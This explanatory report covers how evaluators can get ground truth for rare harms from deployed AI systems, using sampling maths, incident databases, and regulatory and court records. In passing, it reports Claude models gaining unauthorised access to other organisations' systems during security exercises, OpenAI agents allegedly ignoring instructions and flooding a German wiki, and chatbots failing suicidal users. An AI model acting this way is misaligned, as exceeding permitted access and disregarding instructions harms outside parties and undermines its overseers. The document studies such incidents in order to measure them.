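# Sources of ground truth for rare real-world AI harms

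## What ground truth is and why rare AI harms lack it

Ground truth is the best available determination of whether something really happened. Evaluators judge tests and automated detectors against it. The term became common in remote sensing, where researchers used measurements taken on the ground to calibrate readings taken from above. For a deployed AI system, the question is usually whether the system broke a stated rule (a violation) or whether a real person or organisation suffered a consequence (a realised harm). One can occur without the other. For example, if a chatbot gives a customer false legal information and the customer ignores it, there is a violation but no realised harm.

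Suppose a company builds a program that flags suspicious conversations. The program's sensitivity is the share of true violations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it leaves unflagged. Calculating either figure requires a reference set, a collection of cases whose true status someone has already determined. The set also has to be large enough. If it holds ten violations and the program flags nine, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, so the program could be excellent or could miss almost half of violations.

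For common failures, an evaluator can sample conversations at random, ask experts to label them, and have a usable set within weeks. This method fails for rare harms because violations are scarce and discovered late, and the people who hold the records keep them confidential. Even labels for ordinary performance are hard to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which gathered practitioners' views for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing ground truth among the barriers to monitoring because labels for deployed systems are often late, expensive or never available.

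### An invented bank

In an invented example, a bank runs an AI agent that holds 10 million conversations with customers a year. In 200 of them, the agent wrongly tells a customer that a legal right, such as the right to dispute a card payment, does not exist. The evaluator does not know the figure of 200 and has to estimate it.

Exposure is the number of times the harm could have happened, here 10 million conversations. Prevalence is the share of those times that it did happen, here 200 out of 10 million, or 2 per 100,000.

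Rates of this order occur in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They found a form of misbehaviour they call "calculator hacking" in 35.2 of every 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. They set the detection threshold for previously uncatalogued kinds of misbehaviour at about 3 per 100,000, slightly above the bank's rate. Their rates are also only as accurate as the labels, which another language model assigned, and they caution that this grading, though validated, may be imperfect.

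A failure this rare can easily go unnoticed until release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, describe a model that answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that events developers never observed are likely to become prominent when models are used at scale.

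### Why random review fails

Suppose the bank's evaluator draws 10,000 conversations at random and has lawyers read them all. At 2 violations per 100,000 conversations, the sample contains 0.2 violations on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.00002)^10,000, or about 82%. Roughly 16% of such samples contain exactly one violation, which scales up to an estimate of 1,000 a year, five times the true number. No sample of this size can give an estimate near 200, since the only possible estimates are 0, 1,000, 2,000 and so on.

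Finding no violations still limits how high the true rate could plausibly be, and the rule of three gives that limit. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one violation more than 95% of the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it for samples above 30. The paper addresses surgeons who reported series of operations without complications.

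For the bank, 3/10,000 is 0.03%, or 3,000 of 10 million conversations. A review of 10,000 conversations that finds no violations is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to about 3,000 violations a year, which is fifteen times the true number. The review can rule out tens of thousands of violations, but it cannot distinguish an agent that never misstates the law from one that does so every working day.

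The calculation also assumes that the lawyers recognise every violation they read. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper on harms from medical treatment, anyone reading a report of zero events should consider how thorough the search was, as well as how many patients the researchers studied and for how long. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people looking for something rare answer "no" more readily and so miss more of the true cases. If the bank's lawyers overlook half of the violations in front of them, their 10,000 conversations count as only 5,000, and the ceiling rises from 3,000 violations a year to 6,000.

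Reading more conversations turns up violations slowly. The evaluator needs to sample about 150,000 conversations for a 95% chance of including at least one violation. At two minutes each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, and the resulting reference set may contain only one positive case. To collect 100 violations, the lawyers would have to read 5 million conversations on average, half of the year's traffic.

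Machines can do this kind of brute-force search only where labelling takes almost no effort. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, to find true examples of behaviours that a small language model shows as seldom as once in 100,000 responses. At that frequency, 50 million responses would yield about 500 examples. The search was feasible because the responses were at most 50 tokens (word fragments) long and a simple text pattern, such as the presence of a profane word, decided each label. A text pattern cannot determine whether a statement about a customer's legal rights is false.

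### Closed records and late discovery

Scarcity is a bigger problem because people who come across violations don't always report them. Participants in the workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on said that much of the relevant information is proprietary and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and the company may also have promised its business customers confidentiality.

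Insurers are also poorly placed to provide ground truth, though they might be expected to see losses early. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents falls under existing cyber and liability policies, where nobody prices it separately. They want the industry to build a shared incident database that includes private data from policyholders.

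The invented bank's logs contain all 200 violations, but nothing distinguishes them from the other 9,999,800 conversations. An outside researcher cannot see the logs. Customers could help identify the violations, but most of them believe what the agent told them.

Some will find out eventually, perhaps when a relative or a lawyer looks at the case. The reporting delay is the time between a violation and its appearance in a source. This delay tends to make the latest months in any record look safer than they were, and a conversation that an evaluator labels harmless this year may turn out next year to have been a violation.

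A case from 2026 shows all of these obstacles, though it arose in security tests rather than ordinary use. In September Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises and had been told that they had no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had connected them. By July 30, a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had found three of the incidents. The search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which was from January. Anthropic came across that set only in August, while assembling material for METR, an outside evaluator.

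Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Four in 481 million is still not a meaningful prevalence, because the first pass excluded more than 98% of the transcripts and most of those probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. How strongly the result suggests that there were no other such incidents depends on how sensitive both passes were, and the earlier search had already failed once.

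The victims did not supply the missing information. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that analysed the first disclosures, notes that at least some of the affected organisations learned of the intrusions only when Anthropic notified them, months after the earliest activity. Anthropic had begun looking because OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own on July 21.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

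Most evaluators have no access to logs and start from cases that somebody has already made public. For them the important quantity is the detection probability, the chance that a real violation ends up recorded in a given source. It links the record to the world:

recorded cases ≈ exposure × prevalence × detection probability

A count of recorded cases can double because people use the system twice as much, the system becomes twice as harmful, or journalists become twice as likely to report each case. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) warns that raw counts mix these three causes. In its estimate for chatbot conversations about self-harm, the number of bad responses rises while the rate per conversation falls.

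An absence of reports is also weaker evidence that a harm is rare when the harm is less likely to be detected. *Missing data as data* illustrates this with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents truthfully say they have had none, burglary there is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of residents supports much less. Some reporting systems come close to 99% coverage, though no comparable system exists for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's database. More than ten separate channels feed the database, which matters because different people hold different pieces of the information.

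Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to reach a public incident database. They give no numbers for the filters. For illustration only, the last column below assumes that 70% of the bank's remaining violations pass each one.

| Filter | What has to happen | How a violation at the bank can drop out | Left of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The harm occurs and is detectable | The customer believes the agent and gives up the claim | 140 |
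| Attribution | Somebody recognises an AI failure | The customer blames the bank's policy | 98 |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | The bank deletes old chats on schedule | 69 |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The bank settles the complaint privately | 48 |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story | 34 |
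| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor classes it as a customer-service dispute | 24 |

If each of the six steps loses only 30% of the violations that reach it, about 12% (0.7⁶) remain at the end. If each step loses half, the database holds about 3 of the 200. Real loss rates surely vary more from step to step, and a single step that lets almost nothing through is enough to leave the database nearly empty.

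An evaluator who knew that exactly 12% of all violations reach the database could divide the number of recorded cases by 0.12 to get the total. But pass rates differ between kinds of harm, and these differences compound with each filter. If two harms each happen 200 times a year, and a conspicuous one passes each of six filters 90% of the time while a quiet one passes each 50% of the time, the database will end up with about 106 cases of the first and 3 of the second. This distortion is called selection bias, and it arises because recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones.

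According to Mengesha and colleagues, the harms that pass easily are sudden, dramatic and clearly caused by an AI system, and they happen to individual English-speaking consumers who have the means to make themselves heard. One of their examples is a fatal self-driving car crash that a regulator investigates. Algorithmic discrimination that victims challenge in court has a moderate chance of passing. Slow, diffuse harms to people with few resources have a poor chance. For example, a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country may penalise residents of certain postcodes for years until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

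Researchers who work with such records report the same skew. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories, acknowledges that emotional dependence and subtle persuasion seldom produce a discrete, reportable event, and that none of the incidents is told in a child's own words. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, draws its largest block of records from a single independent research site. Companies with mature disclosure programmes are more visible in it, which is one reason it says its counts should not be used to estimate prevalence or compare vendors' risk.

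Most of the bank's violations are quiet harms. The few that become public will tend to come from customers who already knew they had the right, argued with the agent and then complained, so their transcripts will contain many objections. A detector that had only learned to notice arguments would score well on a reference set built from those cases, but it would miss violations where the customer thanked the agent and logged off.

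## Deciding what to count before choosing a source

It is safer for the bank's evaluator to settle four things before turning to a complaints file or a news archive: the event to count, the unit to count it in, the exposure and the period. If the evaluator simply collected whatever looked relevant, the set would reflect what complainants and editors consider a case.

An evaluator who counts cases where "the agent denies a legal right that exists" still has to decide whether to include a denial that the agent takes back two messages later. The unit matters when errors repeat, because an agent that makes the same false statement three times in one chat produces three bad messages but one bad conversation. The evaluator also has to choose the exposure, which is the number of conversations to divide by. Dividing the 200 violations by all 10 million conversations gives 2 per 100,000. If only 50,000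 of those conversations concern legal rights, dividing by 50,000 gives 1 in 250. The first figure describes the bank's traffic as a whole, and the second describes how well the agent handles questions about legal rights. Finally, the evaluator can assign violations to a period by date of conversation or by date of discovery, but using the discovery date puts some of last year's errors into this year's total.

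OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) shows how much the choice of unit and event can change a published figure. The company estimates that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. Neither figure is a share of conversations, though the 0.15% is easy to misread that way.

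Some harms have no natural unit or period. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Nobody can say exactly when the algorithm began to influence the decisions, or when the harm ended for families whose children went into foster care. An editor can record one incident or one for every family, and the two counts will differ by thousands.

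### Four uses of a reference set

How much a skewed set matters depends on what the evaluator wants it for.

To test a detector, the evaluator needs violations that are as hard to spot as real ones, so a set full of arguing customers fails. The set doesn't need realistic proportions. 100 violations and 1,000 harmless conversations can measure sensitivity and specificity, even though the bank's real ratio is about 1 to 50,000. The evaluator does need the real ratio to estimate how many of the detector's alarms will be correct. With 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity, the detector would flag 180 true violations a year and about 10,000 harmless conversations, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right. OpenAI describes the same trade-off in its monitoring and compares it to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

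Estimating a rate requires a sample in which every conversation had a known chance of being included. Complaints and news reports don't meet this condition, however many there are. The sample doesn't need detailed records, and a yes or no for each conversation is enough.

A third use is to check whether a test suite covers known failures. This takes only one well-documented case of each kind, and it doesn't matter if dramatic cases outnumber dull ones. The risk is that the set of cases leaves out some kinds of failure entirely.

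The last use is comparing two versions of a system. Mengesha and colleagues point out that stable biases cancel out if the evaluator measures both versions in the same way. OpenAI relied on this when it compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 77% of the older version's responses complied with the company's standards, against 91% for the newer one. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to provoke bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The fall in the failure rate from 23% to 9%, a drop of about 61%, is therefore evidence of improvement, but neither rate is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT fails real users.

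The size of the improvement is less certain. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), unsafe responses fell by a little under half on two other self-harm tests of the same versions, from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11.0%. The company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the effect of that selection does not cancel out when two versions are compared. If two equally good models each fail on a random 10% of conversations, and both are tested only on conversations where the older model failed, the older one scores 0% and the newer one about 90%.

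### Violation, harm, near miss and hazard

The evaluator also has to decide whether to count near misses and hazards as well as violations and realised harms. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if something had not intervened, as when a relative corrects the bank's agent just before the customer drops a claim. A hazard is anything that could plausibly lead to harm, including a fault that has not yet affected any conversation.

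Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, to critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, or to property, communities or the environment. It classes an event that could plausibly lead to such an incident, including a near miss, as an AI hazard. The AI Incident Database, a public repository that volunteers and editors compile largely from news reports, counts "near harm" as an incident, according to Paeth and colleagues. One of its early entries concerns self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights.

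The EU's AI Act sets a much higher bar. It defines only a "serious incident", in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) confirms that the Act imposes no duty to report lesser incidents. The guidance counts infringements of rights only when the interference is significant and large-scale. It treats an AI system as a cause if the harm would not have happened without the system's failure. A wrong image analysis that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment meets this test, even though the doctor made the final decision.

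The table applies these definitions to five invented events at the bank, on the assumption that the Act's reporting rules would cover its agent.

| Event at the bank | Kind of event | OECD | AI Incident Database | Serious incident in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves out a greeting that the bank's rules require | Violation only | Neither | Neither | No |
| An outdated statute sits in the agent's files, and no customer has asked about it | Hazard | Hazard | "Issue", its term for harm yet to occur | No |
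| The agent denies a right, and a relative corrects it in time | Violation and near miss | Hazard | Incident | No |
| The agent denies a right, and the customer gives up a €300 claim | Violation and realised harm | Incident | Incident | Probably not |
| The agent denies the right to thousands of customers with foreign names | Violation and realised harm | Incident | Incident | Probably |

Companies have to make the same judgement about real events, and they don't make it consistently. In May 2026, thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). They left about 18,000 messages on the site, a wiki for programmers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026). OpenAI filed an incident report with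 the Commission. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, argues that the event does not obviously meet the Act's definition, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious property damage is hard to see. Yet when Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* appeared, OpenAI had not formally reported another security incident, known as RubyGems. A reference set built from filed reports at that point would have included the wiki incident and left out RubyGems, regardless of which did more damage.

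### The SORT question

Mengesha and colleagues' SORT question is a way to write such decisions down. It has four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to the harm), the risk event (the thing to count) and the timeframe. Together they read, "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" For the bank, the question could be, "Among conversations between the agent and retail customers (S) in which the customer asks about a legal right (O), in how many does the agent deny a right that exists (R) per calendar year (T)?" The subject and opportunity together define the exposure, so with this wording the evaluator must measure exposure as the 50,000 relevant conversations rather than the 10 million.

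A question can also be too narrow for the available records. If the evaluator asks about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance, a repository may contain few full matches but many partial ones, such as cases involving adults or people who survived. Mengesha and colleagues treat a high ratio of partial to full matches as a sign that the question may need to be broadened.

The evaluator then needs one estimate for the harm and another for the exposure, and the evidence for each falls into one of four tiers:

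- **Tier 1, direct measurement.** An authoritative source supplies the number. US regulators, for example, recorded 537 relevant crashes of self-driving vehicles in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025.
- **Tier 2, proxies.** No source is complete, so the analyst combines several partial ones. Mengesha and colleagues had to do this for the miles those vehicles drove, which they put at about 57 million and 187 million. Crashes nearly doubled, but crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to about 5.5.
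- **Tier 3, expert judgement.** Public data cannot support even a rough figure, and specialists give a plausible range.
- **Tier 4, abstention.** The experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), and the analyst declines to give an estimate.

A result takes the confidence rating of the weaker of its two estimates, so the crash comparison is rated only medium even though its crash data are excellent. Mengesha and colleagues also decline to classify some trends. One is wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, for which they found only a few documented cases a year and no inventory of searches by state and local police, who run most of the searches. They treat a decision not to classify as a finding because it identifies the missing data.

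### A worked case: chatbots and self-harm

The most instructive example in their paper is the number of conversations per calendar year in which a US user seeks support from a conversational AI system regarding suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the system encourages those thoughts or fails to discourage them.

The researchers first searched two repositories. A language model found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both suicides, and twelve for 2025. Only six of the twelve concerned individuals. Three described safety tests, and three were composite stories about a general pattern. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which gathers news reports automatically, had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and composite stories, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025.

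No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues built a Tier 2 estimate from OpenAI's 0.15%. They started with published numbers of weekly ChatGPT users, took the roughly 18% who live in the United States, and scaled up by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to cover other chatbots. That gave about 34 million US users a week in January 2024 and 243 million by December 2025. In January 2024, 0.15% of 34 million is about 51,000 relevant conversations a week, or about 225,000 over the month. They then assumed that 60% of these drew an undesired response, which makes about 135,000. They kept that share at 60% until July 2025, lowered it to 20% for August and September, and ended the year at 8% as newer models arrived.

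| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cases, AI Incident Database | 2 | 6 |
| Individual cases, OECD monitor | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated relevant conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Undesired responses per relevant conversation | 60% | 33% |

Harm thus grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per exposure fell to about 56% of its earlier level. Mengesha and colleagues call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that use is growing while each use becomes safer. When they simulated the uncertainty, "mitigating" received a weight of 58.6%, "unclassifiable" 31.6%, and "escalating" 9.8%.

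The 60% for 2024 is a rate the researchers assumed. They multiplied exposure by 60% to get harm, so dividing harm by exposure gives 60% again. The 33% is an average of the assumed 60%, 20% and 8%, weighted by the number of conversations in each part of 2025. User numbers affect the trend only through those weights, and the apparent gain in safety comes almost entirely from the assumed response rates.

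Several other assumptions support the totals:

- The 0.15%, which OpenAI published in October 2025, held from January 2024 onwards, in the United States as elsewhere, and for users of every chatbot.
- Each such user had one relevant conversation a week.
- Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent identify the same conversations as a search for support with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, which is a broader category.
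- Shares of web traffic reflect shares of users, and straight lines fill the gaps between published user numbers.
- Users talked to ChatGPT's default model, and other companies' chatbots responded as well or as badly as ChatGPT did at the time.
- An "undesired" response in OpenAI's sense is one that encourages suicidal thoughts or fails to discourage them. Even clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

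The weakest assumption is that failure rates on OpenAI's difficult test conversations apply to ordinary ones, because OpenAI warns against reading them that way. If ordinary conversations went wrong a tenth as often, the totals would be 240,000 and 400,000. The ratio between the years would stay the same if the tests exaggerated every model's failures equally. Other evidence from OpenAI suggests a smaller improvement. Its clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an earlier default model, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% is a reduction of 87%. Applying the clinicians' figure from August 2025 onwards would put the 2025 rate at roughly 43%, which is below 60% but well above 33%.

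Mengesha and colleagues note that the repositories agree with the direction of their estimate, but this adds little support. Their procedure is to abstain when either period has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024. Its apparent harm count for 2025, between about 10,000 and 110,000, comes almost entirely from two composite entries. One of these rests on an OpenAI statement about users who show signs of suicidal thinking, which is also a source for the estimate.

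The two counts also measure different events. The individual cases in the repositories are mostly deaths and injuries, while the estimate counts poor replies. The OECD monitor's three cases for 2025 involve a harm count of four, or one for every million of the estimated 4 million poor replies. That ratio combines the chance that a poor reply contributes to an injury with the chance that the injury reaches the monitor. If one poor reply in 1,000 led to an injury, the monitor caught four of 4,000 injuries, but if only one in a million did, it caught all four. One death may also follow months of conversations that each contain poor replies.

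To learn how many injuries the repositories miss, the evaluator would have to write a second SORT question with death or injury as the risk event. They would then have to find a source that investigates individual cases closely enough to establish the chatbot's role.

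## Enforcement actions and court records

Regulators and courts can examine individual cases more closely than most journalists can. They can question witnesses and compel a company to hand over documents, and the company gets a chance to answer. Their conclusions are often the best evidence anyone will have about a case, but regulators and courts take up few cases and tend to decide them years after the harm.

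### What each stage establishes

Suppose a bank's AI agent wrongly tells a customer that she cannot dispute a card payment. The error can enter an enforcement record only if someone notices it and reports it to a regulator. Even then, the report is only an accusation, and the public seldom sees it.

The regulator may then investigate, usually in confidence. An open investigation shows that officials thought the accusation worth pursuing. They may close it because they cleared the bank, ran out of evidence or moved on to something more urgent, so a closure shows very little and doesn't justify labelling the conversation harmless.

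The regulator decides whether to sue based on the cost, the chance of winning and the example a victory would set, as well as how bad the conduct was. If it sues, it files a complaint, which is often the first detailed public document. The complaint contains what the regulator believes it can prove, and the bank has not yet answered it in court.

Many cases end in a settlement in which the company accepts an order or pays money without admitting wrongdoing. A settlement is weaker evidence than a finding after a trial, because a company may settle a false accusation if fighting it would cost more. In American securities fraud cases, directors' insurance does not cover executives who are convicted, so they have a strong reason to settle before a verdict whether or not they committed fraud.

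A judgment after a trial is stronger because a court has weighed evidence from both sides. An evaluator still has to check whether a ruling decided the facts. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) concerned MiDAS, an automated system the state had used to detect benefit fraud. The court held that people the system had accused could claim damages if they proved their allegations. It did not decide whether the allegations were true, and the state agreed to settle three months later, before any trial.

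### Rite Aid's facial recognition

In December 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement with Rite Aid, a drugstore chain. According to the FTC's complaint, Rite Aid had used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other trouble. The software produced thousands of false matches, which led employees to follow customers, search them, order them out or call the police. Meyer (2023), in *Rite Aid ‘left its customers facing humiliation,’ says FTC*, reports that the conduct lasted from October 2012 to July 2020.

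Victims could not easily report the problem, because a shopper whom staff wrongly accused of theft had no reason to blame software. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from revealing it.

Reuters journalists brought Rite Aid's use of facial recognition to light. They visited all 75 Rite Aid stores in Manhattan and central Los Angeles between October 2019 and July 2020 and found facial recognition systems in 33 of them, according to Gizmodo Australia. Rite Aid told Reuters that it had stopped using the software after the journalists sent it their findings, according to a passage of the investigation reproduced by beSpacific. The FTC filed its complaint more than three years later, about eleven years after the conduct began.

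The settlement supports only a qualified label because Rite Aid neither admitted nor denied the allegations. *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* (Zahn, 2023) reports that the company "fundamentally" disagreed with them. Some of the alleged errors are more convincing because they are evident from the alerts themselves. For example, the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country. An evaluator could reasonably treat such an alert as a probable error even without identifying the customer.

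The Rite Aid case can't be used to calculate a false-match rate. The FTC alleges that Rite Aid had no procedure for tracking how many matches were false, so there is no denominator for the "thousands" of false matches. No one is likely to work out the rate later, because the proposed order requires Rite Aid to delete the images it collected and any algorithms developed from them. Deleting them protects the customers, but it also destroys the material an evaluator would need to retest the system.

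### Michigan's MiDAS system

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS on new claims in October 2013. The agency used the system to accuse people of fraud, often without any human review, and then demanded repayment with heavy penalties. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds. In August 2015 the agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings and assigned trained staff to decide every case.

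Court files can provide detailed accounts of individual cases, such as that of Grant Bauserman, the first named plaintiff in the later lawsuit. On December 3, 2014, the agency accused him of misleading it and told him he owed $19,910. He protested online, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. After eventually reading the information he had submitted, the agency declared its accusation void on September 30, 2015, and later returned the money. An evaluator therefore has a clear label for his case and a date for each step.

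The best-known figure about MiDAS is that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong. It comes from a partial review that Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported in December. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017), the state had reviewed 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965 of those reviewed.

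The completed review gave a lower figure. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) covers 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015 in which people received a fraud penalty and did not appeal. The reversal counts below are calculated from its percentages.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed | Approximate number reversed |
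|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All unappealed cases | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

Applying the first batch's 93% reversal rate to all 62,784 cases would have predicted nearly 59,000 reversals, about 14,500 too many. This is partly because the completed review included cases that an investigator had handled. The first batch also seems to have had an unusually high reversal rate. If all 22,427 of its cases were among the 40,195 decided by computer alone, only about 74% of the remaining computer-only findings were reversed.

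A reversal also doesn't mean that the person owed nothing. According to the agency, in most of the reversed cases people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Such a case counts as a negative when an evaluator tests a fraud detector, but as a positive when the evaluator tests whether a system can find overpayments.

The reversals are good evidence because the agency was correcting its own decisions and had to refund more than $20.8 million as a result. It had less reason to look hard for errors in the 30% of findings it upheld, so those labels deserve less trust.

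The lawsuit would have produced a much smaller reference set. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after March 9, 2015, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022). WXYZ's *3,000 Michiganders will finally be reimbursed after wrongfully accused of unemployment fraud* reports that 3,206 people qualified for the $20 million settlement. That is about 8% of the roughly 40,000 people the agency itself says were wrongly accused, a figure reported in Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). Many of the others were excluded because of a filing deadline or because the state never took their money. An evaluator who treated everyone outside the class as correctly accused would mislabel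 more than 30,000 people.

### Extracting a label and dates

The table sets out what an evaluator could extract from the two cases.

| | Rite Aid | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Staff act against a customer after a false match | The agency accuses someone of fraud without good grounds |
| Best evidence for the label | FTC complaint, settled without admission | The agency's reversal of its own finding |
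| Conduct period | October 2012 to July 2020 | October 2013 to August 2015 |
| Public discovery | July 2020, through Reuters | 2015, when the plaintiffs sued |
| First official account of the scale | December 2023 | December 2016 |
| Resolution | December 2023, when the FTC announced the proposed order | January 29, 2024, when a court approved the settlement |
| From start of conduct to resolution | 11 years and 2 months | 10 years and 3 months |

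Each label needs to record the stage of the case that supports it, such as "alleged", "settled without admission", "admitted" or "found after trial". Later users can then rerun a test on only the strongest cases and see whether the result changes. Labeling each event separately also helps, because one settlement may cover thousands of events that the regulator never examined individually.

The conduct period covers the dates on which the system acted, which can differ from the dates of the underlying records. InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system* reports a state lawyer's disclosure that MiDAS had also searched for fraud in claims up to six years older. A person could thus have received benefits in 2008 and faced an automated accusation in 2014, and an evaluation of MiDAS should date that violation to 2014.

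Discovery has no single date either. Records described in Government Technology indicate that Michigan officials should have known of a data problem more than a year before August 2015. The plaintiffs sued in 2015, and the state published its first error count in December 2016. An evaluator can use the filing date to measure how long the public remained unaware, and December 2016 as the earliest date when reliable labels became available. Recording both dates makes it possible to correct recent counts for delay later.

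### Measuring what enforcement misses

Enforcement records can't show how many violations never led to a case. Economists found a way to estimate this number for corporate fraud after Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest American accounting firms, collapsed following the fraud at its client Enron.

Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. Journalists, investors and short sellers (traders who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for another fraud like Enron's. Frauds at these companies therefore became much more likely to be exposed, for reasons unrelated to how much fraud the companies had committed.

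Let *p* be the share of other companies that committed fraud before the collapse, and let *d* be the chance that a fraud at one of them came to light. For Andersen's former clients, call the same two quantities *q* and *e*. Nobody can observe any of these four directly, but anyone can count the frauds that surfaced in each group:

share caught among other companies = p × d

share caught among former Andersen clients = q × e

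Dividing the first line by the second gives (*p* × *d*) / (*q* × *e*). If fraud was equally common in both groups, *p* equals *q* and the ratio simplifies to *d* / *e*. Since the chance *e* cannot exceed 1, *d* cannot exceed the ratio. For example, if 2% of other companies and 6% of former Andersen clients were caught, the normal chance of detection would be at most one third.

The economists compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies, counting misconduct that began before November 30, 2001, and surfaced by the end of 2003. The ratio was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed and 0.34 for corrections of published accounts that went beyond clerical errors. Two broader measures gave higher ratios, 0.47 for securities fraud lawsuits and 0.52 for enforcement releases by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. Their preferred estimate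 of detection is 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. It combines the first two measures because new auditors were best placed to uncover that kind of misconduct.

The result depends most on the assumption that fraud was equally common in both groups. The economists compared the groups on eight measures for the years before the collapse and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The two groups were also caught at similar rates in 2004–2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded, which supports the assumption. If Andersen's clients had been 1.5 times as likely to commit fraud, the normal detection rate could be as high as 50%.

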